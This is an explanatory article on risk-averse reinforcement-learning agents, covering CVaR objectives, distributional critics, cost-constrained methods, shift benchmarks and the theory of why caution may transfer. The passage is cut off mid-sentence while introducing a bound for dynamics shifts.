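# Do risk-averse reinforcement-learning agents stay cautious when the environment or their observations change?

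## What is a risk-averse reinforcement-learning agent?

Reinforcement learning is a type of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment such as a video game, a simulated robot's workspace or a road network. Ordinary training aims for good results on average, so the agent will accept a small chance of disaster in exchange for a slightly better typical result. This is a much bigger problem in a car than in a game. Risk-averse reinforcement learning gives bad outcomes extra weight, either during training or when the agent picks its actions. Risk-averse agents usually learn in simulation and then have to work somewhere else, where the robot may be heavier, the sensors noisier or the hazards unfamiliar. Whether they stay cautious there depends partly on what kind of caution they have.

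At each time step, the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and chooses an action. The rule that maps states to actions is its policy, which in a deep agent is a neural network. The environment then gives the agent a numerical reward and a new state, and this repeats until the episode ends. The return is the sum of the rewards in one episode. Most algorithms discount it by multiplying each reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where γ is slightly below 1. Even under a fixed policy, the return varies between episodes because the environment, and often the policy, is partly random.

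A value function predicts future return. The usual one, Q(s, a), gives the average return after action a in state s. It satisfies the Bellman equation, Q(s, a) = E[r + γQ(s′, a′)], which means the value equals the average of the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state and action. An agent that maximises this average return is risk-neutral. Théate and Ernst (2022) point out in *Risk-Sensitive Policy with Distributional Reinforcement Learning* that most reinforcement-learning algorithms rely on the average alone.

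Research on safety often adds another signal, the cost, which penalises unsafe events separately from the reward. A simulated robot might incur a cost of 1 for every step it spends in a hazardous area, with a limit of 25 per episode. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022) explain in *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic* that separating the two signals means the designer doesn't have to find one reward function that strikes the right balance between safety and performance.

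### Conditional value-at-risk

The commonest measure of bad outcomes in this field comes from finance. Conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, is the average return over the worst fraction α of episodes. The fraction α is the risk level. At α = 1 CVaR is the ordinary average, and a smaller α means more caution. (Some papers count from the other end, so that 0.9 in their notation equals α = 0.1.)

Suppose a risky action returns 10 in 99.5% of episodes and −100 in the other 0.5%, while a safe action always returns 7. The risky action's mean return is 0.995 × 10 − 0.005 × 100 = 9.45, so a risk-neutral agent chooses it. An agent that maximises CVaR at α = 0.1 instead compares the actions' average returns over the worst 10% of episodes. For the risky action, these are the 0.5% that return −100 and another 9.5% that return 10, so its CVaR is (0.005 × −100 + 0.095 × 10) / 0.1 = 4.5. The safe action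 has a CVaR of 7 at every risk level, so this agent chooses it.

Whether the agent takes the gamble depends on α. For any α of at least 0.005, the gamble's CVaR is 10 − 0.55/α, which is 7.25 at α = 0.2 and −1 at α = 0.05. An agent at α = 0.2 would therefore take the gamble, even though it would usually be described as risk-averse. Below an α of about 0.18, the agent would decline it.

The formal definition needs some care with returns that come in lumps, like these. Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025), in *Return Capping*, define CVaR as an average of quantiles,

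CVaR = (1/α) ∫₀^α q(u) du,

where q(u), the u-quantile, is the lowest return that at least a fraction u of episodes fall at or below. This gives 4.5. Many papers use a shorter form, the average of all returns at or below the α-quantile, but the two agree only when returns vary continuously. In the example the 0.1-quantile is 10, every episode lies at or below it, and the short form gives back the plain mean of 9.45.

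### Training on the worst episodes

The most direct way to make an agent cautious is to train it on its worst episodes. Policy-gradient methods adjust the weights of the policy network so that actions with good results become more probable. In the CVaR version, the agent plays a batch of N episodes. The algorithm ranks them by return, finds the α-quantile and keeps only the αN episodes with the lowest returns. It weights each of these episodes by its return minus the quantile, which is zero or negative, so the update makes the episode's actions less probable in proportion to how far its return falls below the quantile. The agent then plays a new batch.

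This method wastes most of its data. At α = 0.05, Mead and colleagues note, it discards 95% of episodes. The discarded episodes are also the best ones, so when the agent stumbles on a good action early in training, it may never learn from it, a problem called blindness to success. The learning signal can disappear entirely if the worst returns are all equal. For example, if a policy always chooses the gamble above, about 61% of batches of 100 episodes contain no disaster. Every return in those batches is 10, so every weight is zero and the agent learns nothing.

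Mead and colleagues propose keeping all the episodes and capping their returns instead. Any return above a cap C counts as C, so the agent can improve only by raising returns that are below C. They prove that if C equals the α-quantile of the returns of the best CVaR policy, any policy that maximises the average capped return also maximises CVaR. In the example, the cap would be 7. The gamble's capped average is then 0.995 × 7 − 0.5 = 6.465, which is lower than the safe action's. The right cap isn't known beforehand, so the algorithm has to estimate it from recent batches during training.

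Current methods still vary in how well they work. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, compared several of them in tasks where the cautious behaviour is easy to recognise. One was a maze whose shortest route crosses a square with a random reward, which has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 30. At α = 0.1, the longer route is better. Each update used 20 episodes, but the plain CVaR policy gradient learns from only the worst two of these, and it failed to find a reasonable policy. Return capping reached high returns but did not settle on the cautious route in all ten training runs. Luo and Delage's own method, which adds a term for the lower quantiles that uses every episode, quickly did so and kept to that route. In a lunar-landing task at α = 0.2, landing on the right earned a noisy bonus, and only their agent came close to landing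 on the left, the cautious choice, every time.

These tests used the unchanged training environment. So a CVaR objective doesn't guarantee cautious behaviour even there, and when such an agent fails in a new environment, it may not have learned much caution during training.

CVaR can also be used as a constraint, where the agent maximises average return while keeping the CVaR of its cost under a limit. High costs are the bad outcomes, so CVaR here averages the highest fraction α of costs. Some methods estimate this quantity directly from sampled episodes, but *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* (2023) warns that the estimation error can grow when the state has many dimensions. Using CVaR as a constraint also still wastes data, because the effective sample size is only αN, according to the analysis in *Cantelli Constrained Policy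 Optimization* (2026).

### Learning the whole distribution of returns

A distributional agent learns the distribution of possible returns for each action, not only the average. The critic, the part of the agent that makes these estimates, can be trained with quantile regression. For the 0.1-quantile, this method penalises an overestimate nine times as much as an underestimate of the same size, so the estimate settles where about a tenth of returns fall below it.

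In *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues (2018) built a network that takes the quantile level as an input, so one critic can estimate any quantile of the return. Averaging its estimates over levels drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 gives the mean return. Drawing levels only between 0 and α gives an estimate of CVaR instead, and the agent becomes risk-averse by choosing the action with the highest CVaR estimate.

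A distributional agent doesn't have to use the distribution to avoid risk. Dabney and colleagues observed that earlier distributional agents chose actions only by the mean, as standard agents do. Researchers liked them because learning the distribution improved data efficiency and final performance. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) likewise notes that the method supplies a distribution, which someone must still turn into an objective with an attitude to risk. Théate and Ernst do this by changing only how the agent chooses actions. Their agent scores each action by a weighted average of its mean and its CVaR. With equal weights and α = 0.1, the gamble in the earlier example scores 6.975, just below the safe action's 7.

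Comparing every action is impossible when actions are continuous, as with a steering angle. Distributional soft actor-critic instead uses a separate policy network, the actor, which learns to produce actions that the critic rates highly. The word "soft" refers to a bonus for keeping some randomness in the policy. Choi, Dance and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-Conditioned Distributional Soft Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*, describe how the cautious version replaces the critic's average with an average over its lower quantiles. Their own variant also takes the risk level as an input, so a user can change it without retraining. One reason they give for wanting such agents is that some risk measures come with guarantees against errors in the model of the environment. Not every algorithm called distributional soft actor-critic is risk-averse. The one in *Encoding Distributional Soft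 Actor-Critic for Autonomous Driving in Multi-lane Scenarios* (2021) learns the distribution to stop the critic from overestimating returns, not to make the agent cautious.

Dabney and colleagues distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness inherent in the environment, from epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the estimates themselves due to lack of experience. The learned distribution captures only the first, so a critic can predict a narrow range of acceptable returns for a situation that rarely appeared in training.

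### Caution at each step and over a whole episode

In *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* (2022), Lim and Malik proved that an agent can pick the action with the best CVaR at every step without getting the best CVaR over the episode. One of their counterexamples uses α = 0.1. With probability 0.8, the episode pays 1 and ends. Otherwise, the agent reaches a second state, where it must choose between a sure 0.01 and a bet that pays 1 with probability 0.8 and nothing with probability 0.2.

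In the second state, the worst tenth of the bet's outcomes are all zeros, so its CVaR is 0 and the sure 0.01 looks better. Over the whole episode, however, an agent that takes the sure payment ends with 0.01 in 20% of episodes, so its CVaR is 0.01. An agent that bets ends with nothing only if it is unlucky twice, which happens in 4% of episodes. The worst tenth of its episodes consists of that 4% and another 6% that end with 1, so its CVaR is 0.6. The step-by-step choice considers only the bad luck still to come and ignores the bad luck that brought the agent to the second state.

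Whole-episode CVaR is usually called static. Dynamic, or nested, CVaR applies the measure again at every step, and it is easier to compute because the problem can be split into steps. But this compounds pessimism, as *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) explains. At α = 0.5, dynamic CVaR assumes that every transition falls in the worse half of those possible, which over ten independent steps has a probability of about one in a thousand. Lim and Malik show that dynamic CVaR can also be too optimistic, and that the common method for distributional agents, picking actions by CVaR at each step, does not in general optimize either static or dynamic CVaR.

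An agent that optimises static CVaR generally has to track the reward it has collected so far, because a risk that is acceptable after good returns may not be acceptable after poor ones. Bäuerle and Ott (2011) therefore add a running record of the collected reward to the state. In the original form of their method, the learning signal arrives only at the end of the episode, which makes learning hard. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) spreads the signal over the steps and proves that the resulting update converges. It also notes that most policy-gradient methods for CVaR still search only among policies that depend on the present state alone, which are not enough in general. Many published "CVaR agents" thus optimise an approximation to static CVaR.

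### Limits on cost

Much of the research on safe reinforcement learning uses agents with no special concern for the tail. An average-cost agent maximises its average return while keeping its average cost under the limit. The standard technique, as Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints*, set it out, is to maximise

average return − λ × (average cost − limit),

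where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, acts as the price of cost. The algorithm raises λ while the agent is over its limit and lowers it again when there is room to spare. PPO-Lagrangian, a frequent baseline, combines this with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular policy-gradient algorithm. The agent that Zhang and colleagues themselves propose learns a full distribution of costs but limits only its mean, so it is distributional and an average-cost agent at once.

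An agent can meet a limit on average cost and still have some very costly episodes. For example, an agent with a cost of 0 in nine episodes out of ten and 250 in the tenth meets a limit of 25 exactly. Worst-case soft actor-critic, the algorithm of Yang and colleagues, instead applies the limit to the average cost of the worst outcomes. A second critic, for safety, learns the distribution of future cost. The algorithm averages the highest-cost fraction α of that distribution and adjusts λ by comparing this tail average, rather than the mean, with the limit. Setting α = 1 includes the whole distribution, which turns the method back into an average-cost agent.

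Yang and colleagues built on soft actor-critic, a risk-neutral algorithm that ignores cost. They tried two safety critics, one that learns quantiles and one that assumes the costs follow a bell curve. In the PointGoal navigation task, a simulated robot steers towards a goal past several hazards and a fragile vase, with a cost limit of 25. The team ran each trained agent for 1,000 episodes.

| Agent | Limit applies to | Average return | Average cost | Average cost, worst half of episodes |
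|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic | nothing | 28.85 | 62.77 | 71.59 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | average cost | 17.81 | 24.47 | 30.11 |
| Worst-case soft actor-critic, quantile critic, α = 1 | average cost | 15.46 | 23.41 | 28.74 |
| Worst-case soft actor-critic, quantile critic, α = 0.5 | worst half | 9.23 | 20.80 | 22.60 |
| Worst-case soft actor-critic, bell-curve critic, α = 0.5 | worst half | 19.50 | 37.23 | 38.29 |

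PPO-Lagrangian met the limit on average but exceeded it by a fifth in the worse half of its episodes. The fairest comparison is between the two agents with the quantile critic, which differ only in α. Applying the limit to the worst half of episodes instead of the average brought that half under 25 but reduced the agent's return by 40%. That is a large loss, given that α = 0.5 is only mildly cautious.

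The bell-curve agent had the same tail limit but exceeded it by a wide margin. Yang and colleagues found that its λ soon fell to a small value, apparently because the critic wrongly rated the policy as safe, and the policy then stopped getting safer. How well a tail limit works depends on how accurately the critic estimates the tail.

Newer algorithms keep the basic design. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) estimates the tail in much the same way, by sampling upper cost quantiles. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) also limits the CVaR of cost. Its agent kept average cost below 25 in nearly all the speed-control and navigation tasks tested, and lowering the risk level from 1 also reduced average cost during training.

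## How are these agents tested under changed conditions, and what can mislead the test?

All the results so far come from agents running in the kind of environment they trained in. To find out whether caution survives a change, researchers train an agent in one set of conditions and run it in another, usually without further learning, which makes it a zero-shot test. The conclusions depend on which conditions the researchers change and how they score the agent.

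### What can change between training and test

Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, take a single step, with state s, observation o (what the agent perceives of the state), action a, next state s′ and reward r, and write its probability as a product of five factors:

p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′)

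A shift can start in any one of the five factors while the others stay the same. The factor p(s) matters only at the start of an episode, since every later state follows from the step before.

| What changes | Example | Name |
|---|---|---|
| Initial states | Hazards start in new positions or numbers | Layout shift |
| Observation mechanism | A sensor becomes noisy | Observation shift |
| Policy implementation | The robot's computer rounds the network's outputs | (none in common use) |
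| Transition dynamics | The robot is heavier or the floor more slippery | Dynamics shift |
| Reward mechanism | The same collision now earns a different penalty | (none in common use) |

A layout shift counts as a change in initial states because the objects in a room are part of the state when the episode begins. Wibowo and colleagues put an experiment that moved between 2 and 10 of the 15 unsafe squares in a grid in this category. Noise added to an action after the agent has chosen it counts as a dynamics shift, because the same choice now leads to a different result. Variation alone isn't a shift, so obstacles that move by the same rule in training and in the test don't count as one, even though their positions differ at every step.

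An unseen hazard type is a kind of danger that never occurred in training, and it can change several components at once. A new object in the room changes the initial state, and if it moves in a way that nothing did in training, it also changes the dynamics. If an object that was harmless in training now incurs a cost, the reward mechanism has changed (counting cost as a kind of reward). The agent may also need new sensors to perceive the object.

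The choice of component to change matters because an agent can cope well with a change in one and badly with a change in another. Wibowo and colleagues compared published results for agents that learn from images, none of them risk-averse. On tasks with a simulated hand and without any change, the agents PIE-G and SGQN succeeded roughly 86% and 89% of the time. After a large change in the colours of the scene, PIE-G still succeeded 60% of the time and SGQN only 32%. After a large change in the camera view, PIE-G succeeded 16% of the time and SGQN 51%.

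They also ran three risk-neutral algorithms in a grid world and let them keep learning after the change. They scored each algorithm from 0 to 1 on performance and recovery. When the obstacles began to move, deep Q-learning scored 0.84 and PPO scored 0.39. When the observations shifted, PPO scored 0.73 and deep Q-learning scored 0.53. Each score is an average of five runs that varied widely, so the smaller differences between the algorithms mean little.

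Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) found something similar in a larger study, *RobustRLlib*, which tested 17 algorithms under 273 disturbance settings. Most of the algorithms were robust methods, which train an agent to withstand disturbances or errors in the model of its environment. These did better on average than standard agents, but both groups got much worse as the shifts grew. The kind of shift a method was designed for did not reliably predict which shifts it handled well. A CVaR objective usually isn't aimed at any particular shift, so there is even less reason to assume that success in one test will extend to others.

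### Changed physics in MuJoCo

Researchers usually test agents under dynamics shifts on locomotion tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The agent controls the joints of a simple robot, such as the one-legged Hopper or the two-legged HalfCheetah, and earns reward mainly for moving forward. According to *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022), early tests varied the robot's mass, the friction of the ground and the damping of the joints, and later tests applied the same approach to more robots.

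*RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) provides this kind of test for six tasks. The suite includes preset ranges for the physical parameters, functions for setting them, and a second group of tests in which outside forces push the robot. It was designed for robust methods, which can train agents across the whole range. For a zero-shot test, the agent should train only at the standard values.

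The tests with altered mass in *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) don't show whether an agent can carry a load, because they add little or no weight. HalfCheetah's torso mass ranges from 0.1 to 7.0, but the standard value is 6.36, so some torsos weigh almost nothing and none are more than about 10% heavier than usual. Hopper's torso normally has a mass of 3.53 and its range stops at 3.0, so every Hopper in the test is lighter than the standard one. Friction can increase much more. HalfCheetah's ranges from 0.1 to 4.0, which is ten times the standard value of 0.4.

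The standard locomotion tasks also have no cost signal. Researchers can measure the average return or the CVaR of the return, but they can't count safety violations unless they add a rule that defines them.

### Safety-Gymnasium

Most tests with an explicit cost use Safety-Gymnasium or its predecessor, OpenAI's Safety Gym. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) offers five single-agent robots for its navigation tasks. Point can turn and move forwards or backwards, Car has two driven wheels, Racecar steers like a real car, and Ant and Doggo walk on four legs. In the Goal task, the robot goes to a target, which then moves to a new place. In Push, it moves a box to the target, and in Button, it has to touch the highlighted button among several. Other tasks reward circling, crossing a map or moving fast under a speed limit.

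Four kinds of object make navigation dangerous:

- Hazards are areas of the floor that incur a cost while the robot is inside them.
- Vases are fragile objects that the robot shouldn't touch or move.
- Pillars are large, fixed obstacles.
- Gremlins are objects that move around by themselves.

Ji and colleagues used the same cost limit as Yang and colleagues, 25 per episode. Episodes last 1,000 steps, so if each unsafe step adds 1 to the cost, the robot can be unsafe for up to 2.5% of an episode without exceeding the limit.

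Each task has three difficulty levels, and level 0 has no costs. Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* page lists eight hazards and one harmless vase at level 1. Level 2 has ten hazards and ten vases, and the vases incur a cost. Its *Push* page lists two hazards and one harmless pillar at level 1. Level 2 has four hazards and four pillars, and the pillars incur a cost. Its *Button* page lists four gremlins and four hazards at level 1, and six gremlins and eight hazards at level 2. Pressing the wrong button also incurs a cost.

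The robot perceives objects through simulated lidar, a sensor that measures the distance to things around it. Unlike a real lidar, each simulated one detects only one class of object, according to Safety-Gymnasium's *Objects* page. Each class has 16 readings, so an agent in Goal at level 1 has 48, covering the target, hazards and vases. Button needs 64. A policy network accepts a fixed number of inputs, so a policy trained in Goal can't run in Button without modification, and it has no input for detecting Button's gremlins.

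Safety-Gymnasium places objects at random in every episode, so a new layout at the same level is not a shift from training. Moving from level 1 to level 2 of Goal is a shift, and it needs no new code because the inputs are the same. The area for placing objects grows from 3 × 3 to 4 × 4, and the number of costly objects rises from 8 to 20, or from about 0.9 to 1.25 per unit of area. Vases also change from harmless to costly. If the agent's cost rises, the cause may be the new layout, or the agent may be driving into vases because it learned that they didn't matter. The change in vases also makes this move between levels the nearest thing to a ready-made test of an unseen hazard type. To test a layout shift alone, the experimenter has to change only the number or placement of the hazards, which the settings allow.

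Experimenters also have to build dynamics shifts. *SPiDR* (2025) modifies level 2 of Goal for the Point robot so that joint damping, mass and motor strength vary in the test, while damping and mass stay fixed during training. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) varies gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction for the Point and Car robots. Its hardest test draws these parameters from the ranges 0.15 to 0.3 and 1.7 to 2.5, and also adds obstacles. If an agent fails that test, the result alone can't show whether the changed physics or the added obstacles caused the failure.

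### Robust-Gymnasium

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of more than sixty tasks, with separate modules that can disturb the observations or rewards the agent receives, its actions, and the environment. The disturbance can be random noise, or an opponent (even a large language model) can choose it to do as much damage as possible. It can also be a lasting change to the robot, such as a torso lengthened from 0.3 to 0.5, or to its surroundings, such as a table placed further away or a second robot arm that gets in the way.

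Users can apply a disturbance in both training and testing, or only in testing. Only the second is a zero-shot test. In Gu and colleagues' experiments, PPO, a risk-neutral agent, lost performance faster when the noise in its observations or actions appeared only in testing. They also tested two average-cost agents on a walking robot, with noise in the actions or in the observed cost, but those agents were also trained with the noise. One of them, PCRPO, did better with noise than without it. The robot experiments are useful evidence about training with noise, but they don't show whether caution learned without noise would carry over to noisy conditions.

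Tests that disturb the reward need similar care, because an ordinary trained policy doesn't use the reward to choose its actions. Noise in the reward can change the policy's behaviour only if the noise was present during training.

| Test bed | Cost signal | Ready-made shifts | Shifts to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo tasks in RRLS | No | Mass, friction, outside forces | Observation noise, layouts, hazards |
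| Safety-Gymnasium | Yes | More objects in a larger area; vases or pillars that become costly | Changed physics, sensor noise, layout changes alone, most new hazard types |
| Robust-Gymnasium | In nine locomotion tasks | Noise in observations, actions or rewards; changed physics; some changed surroundings | Navigation among hazards, new types of costly object |

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) describes RRLS and Robust-Gymnasium as still new and not widely adopted. No test bed in the table combines a room of objects to avoid with ready-made changes to the physics and the sensors, though a test of general caution needs that combination most.

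### How the results can mislead

Papers often report the percentage of its return that an agent loses after a shift, which can make an agent with a lower return look more robust. If one agent's return falls from 3,000 to 2,400 and another's falls from 1,000 to 950, the first loses 20% and the second only 5%, but the first has the higher return in both conditions. Risk-averse agents often start with a lower return, like the one in Yang and colleagues' experiment that gave up 40% of it, so percentage losses tend to make them look better than they are.

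An agent can lose a smaller share of its return than another and still perform worse. The driving results that Wibowo and colleagues collected include an example with two agents that are not risk-averse, DrQ and SRM. Under the hardest weather and lighting, DrQ lost about 40% of its return and SRM lost about 51%, but SRM's return was still higher, at 45 compared with 23. SRM also did better in the two milder settings, by 90 to 32 and 63 to 22. DrQ lost less because its return was lower to begin with, and it did better than SRM only on changed road layouts, by 16 to 13.

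Cost has the opposite problem, because an agent can keep it low by doing nothing. An agent that stands still in a safe place incurs no cost in any layout or under any physics, unless something moving runs into it. In Ji and colleagues' results for Doggo at level 2 of Goal, PPO, which ignores cost, earned a reward of 42.04 with a cost of 123.3. Seven of the eight average-cost agents had a cost of exactly zero and a reward of 0.09 or less, so they made practically no progress towards the target. They would probably also pass a zero-shot safety test, but that would not show that they had learned to avoid hazards.

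Reporting reward without cost is just as misleading. At level 1 of Goal with the Point robot, Ji and colleagues' PPO agent had a reward of 26.32 and a cost of 48.20. At level 2, the reward was 26.43 and the cost was 159.28. The agents trained separately at each level, so the comparison doesn't test transfer, but it shows that cost can more than triple while reward barely changes.

Measuring rare disasters also takes many test episodes. The agent from the previous section has a 10% chance of a cost of 250 in each episode, and otherwise a cost of 0. Researchers who run it for ten episodes have a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of seeing no cost. Even in a larger sample, CVaR at α = 0.1 is estimated from only the worst tenth of the episodes. More test episodes don't make up for too few training runs, however. Two runs of the same algorithm with different random seeds can produce quite different policies,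 and testing one policy for a thousand episodes doesn't show how the other behaves.

Tuning on the test conditions can also inflate a risk-averse agent's score. The agent has at least one extra setting, α, and researchers may try several values and report the one that does best after the shift. Suppose ten values are equally good and their measured returns vary normally by chance, with a standard deviation of 200. The best of the ten would be expected to score about 300 above the true average, while a risk-neutral agent tested once would get no such boost. Gu and colleagues warn that researchers often evaluate robust agents in one-off environments that can be narrow or over-fitted to the proposed algorithm. To avoid tuning on the test conditions, researchers can choose α in the training environment, or under one set of changes, and keep a different set for the final test.

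### The comparison a sound test needs

The basic test compares risk-averse and risk-neutral versions of the same algorithm. If a CVaR agent built on one algorithm beats a risk-neutral agent built on another, the difference may come from the network, the exploration or the amount of training. This problem is easy to avoid with a distributional agent, since setting the CVaR level α to 1 gives the risk-neutral version. Both versions should face the same test, with reward and cost measured before and after the shift.

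Here is a made-up result for a task with a cost limit of 25:

| Agent | Reward before | Reward after | Cost before | Cost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 28 | 24 | 60 | 90 |
| Risk-averse | 15 | 13 | 20 | 45 |

The risk-averse agent is still safer than the other agent after the shift, with half the cost. However, it now exceeds a limit that it met before, and its cost has more than doubled, while the other agent's rose by half. Reporting only one of these facts could make the same agent look like a success or a failure.

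The risk-averse agent also earns about half as much reward, so its cost may be lower simply because it does less. Comparing it with a third agent can help to check this. The third is an average-cost agent with a limit chosen so that its average cost before the shift is also 20. If the risk-averse agent has a lower cost than this agent after the shift, at a similar reward, the reason is probably its focus on the worst episodes.

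## Why would caution learned in one environment carry over to another?

There are two main theoretical arguments that caution should carry over. The first is that, by the definition of CVaR, improving the worst episodes also prepares an agent for an environment where bad luck is more common. The second is that an agent has less to lose from a change if its best and worst states have similar values, and that a CVaR constraint could make those values more similar. The theorems behind both arguments are correct, but they cover fewer kinds of change than the arguments suggest.

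### Making bad luck more likely

CVaR has a second definition, known as the dual form. Imagine an opponent who can change the probabilities of an agent's outcomes. The new probabilities must still add up to 1, and the opponent can't multiply any outcome's probability by more than 1/α. CVaR at level α is the lowest average return the opponent can cause. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, write this as

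CVaR_α(Z) = min E[ξZ], where 0 ≤ ξ ≤ 1/α and E[ξ] = 1.

Here Z is the return and ξ is the multiplier the opponent gives to each outcome.

An example with α = 0.1 shows why this matches the earlier definition. The largest multiplier is then 10, so the opponent does best by making the lowest return ten times as likely, then the next lowest, and so on until the new probabilities add up to 1. This happens once it has covered the worst tenth of the original outcomes, because 10 × 0.1 = 1. All better outcomes now have a probability of zero, so the new average is the average over the worst tenth.

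In the gamble from the first section, which returns 10 in 99.5% of episodes and −100 in the rest, the opponent can raise the chance of a −100 return from 0.5% to 5%. The average return is then 0.05 × −100 + 0.95 × 10 = 4.5, which equals the CVaR of the original gamble.

A policy's CVaR also guarantees a minimum average return when the environment changes within a certain limit. If the CVaR is 4.5 at α = 0.1, the policy's average return will be at least 4.5 in any environment where no outcome is more than ten times as likely as it was in training. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, describe this limit, 1/α, as a perturbation budget, which grows as α gets smaller.

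The cautious agent can still do worse than a risk-neutral one after some changes. If the chance of disaster doubles to 1%, the gamble still returns 8.9 on average, while the safe action returns 7. The safe action has the higher average only if disaster becomes about 5.5 times as likely as in training. This kind of caution should therefore lower the average return after a small shift and raise it after a large one.

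### Spreading the changes over an episode

*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) applies this idea to whole episodes. The opponent can multiply the probability of each transition, but the product of the multipliers along any episode can't exceed 1/α. The paper proves that the CVaR of the total cost equals the highest average cost this opponent can cause.

The proof uses the fact that an episode's probability is the product of its transition probabilities. If each transition probability is multiplied by some number, the episode's probability is multiplied by the product of those numbers. The limit on that product is the same as the limit in the dual form when the outcomes are whole episodes. The opponent may need to base its choices on everything that has happened so far in the episode for the two sides to be exactly equal. An opponent that can react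 only to the current state may do less damage, so the guarantee still holds.

At α = 0.1, the opponent can make one transition ten times as likely, two transitions each about 3.2 times as likely, or ten transitions each about 1.26 times as likely. This describes occasional bad luck well, but a dynamics shift such as a slippery floor affects every step.

Suppose a robot has a 1% chance of slipping at each step in training and a 2% chance in the test. At α = 0.1, the guarantee covers this change only if no sequence becomes more than 10 times as likely. In a 100-step episode, any particular sequence with four slips becomes about 6 times as likely, and one with five slips about 12 times. Only about 5% of test episodes have five or more slips, so the guarantee almost covers the change. It doesn't cover the same doubling in a 1,000-step episode, where the robot will typically slip about 20 times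 and any particular sequence with 20 slips is about 50 times as likely as in training.

Dynamic CVaR, which applies the measure again at every step, handles lasting changes better. Chow and colleagues credit Osogami with showing in 2012 that it corresponds to an opponent with a fresh budget at each step. At α = 0.5, it covers a permanent doubling of the slip rate in an episode of any length. Its disadvantage is the compounding pessimism described earlier. *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that only a few studies have explored the equivalence between risk sensitivity and robustness.

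Chow and colleagues also proposed a planning algorithm for finding the policy with the best CVaR. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) showed in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that it can return a worse policy. The algorithm lets the agent choose its actions after seeing how the opponent divides its budget, when the agent should have to commit to a policy first. This error doesn't affect the equivalence, which is about a fixed policy. Godbout and Durand later proved that the algorithm's evaluation method can make a policy's CVaR look better than it is, but never worse. They recommend training a separate policy for each risk level of interest.

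### Hazards that never occurred in training

The opponent can only multiply probabilities, so, as Godbout and Durand point out, the reweighting affects only events with a nonzero probability. A hazard that couldn't occur in training therefore has no effect on CVaR.

Suppose the agent in the earlier example has a third action, which always returns 8 in training. Its CVaR is 8 at every risk level, so even an extremely cautious agent prefers it to the safe action, which returns 7. In the test, a new hazard makes the third action return −100 in 5% of episodes, and its average falls to 2.6. A smaller α wouldn't have helped, because as α approaches zero, CVaR approaches the worst return possible in training, which for this action was 8.

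A rare hazard can cause the same problem. If a disaster happens once in 100,000 episodes and the agent trains for 10,000, it has about a 90% chance of never seeing the disaster. If it never does, its training data look the same as if the disaster were impossible.

The guarantee might still cover a new hazard by luck, if the hazard leads to returns that already occurred in training and doesn't make any of them more than ten times as likely. However, training gave the agent no reason to avoid the new hazard, so nothing keeps accidents involving it rare.

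Zero probabilities also matter for changes in physics. According to its documentation, MuJoCo's simulations are deterministic, so each combination of state and action leads to exactly one next state, and every other next state has a probability of zero. If a heavier torso makes the robot move even slightly differently, the robot enters a state that had zero probability under the original physics, and the opponent in Chow and colleagues' theorem can't produce that change at any α.

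A CVaR agent in MuJoCo can still learn from differences between episodes, but these come only from the starting state and from randomness in its own actions. In some tasks, the starting states are nearly identical. In Gymnasium, a widely used library of reinforcement-learning environments, each starting position and velocity in the Hopper task varies by at most 0.005 in either direction by default, so the agent mostly learns to be careful about its own random actions.

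One solution is to vary the environment during training. Rigter and colleagues consider an agent that doesn't know which of several possible environments it is in, and apply CVaR to its return across all of them. They prove that the opponent must divide its budget between making bad environments more likely and making bad transitions within them more likely. If there are ten equally likely torso masses and α = 0.1, the opponent can make the worst mass certain, but this uses its whole budget and leaves none for making bad transitions more likely. The opponent still can't make a mass outside the ten more likely, because that mass has a probability of zero.

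Another solution is to generate new episodes. Foffano, Russo and Proutiere (2025), in *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, trained a diffusion model to produce whole episodes and steered it towards those with low returns. Some of these episodes can come from parts of the environment that the agent hasn't explored, so this method can go beyond reweighting, but their usefulness depends on how well the diffusion model predicts what would happen there.

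### The gap between the best and worst states

Ying, Zhou and colleagues (2022) give a different argument in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk*. They define the value function range as the best state's value minus the worst state's, where a state's value is the average return the agent's policy earns from there. Changed physics sends the agent to different states, but if the range is small, those states have similar values and the change can't do much harm.

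To measure the size of the change, they use total-variation distance, which is the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into another. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Their bound for a dynamics shift is

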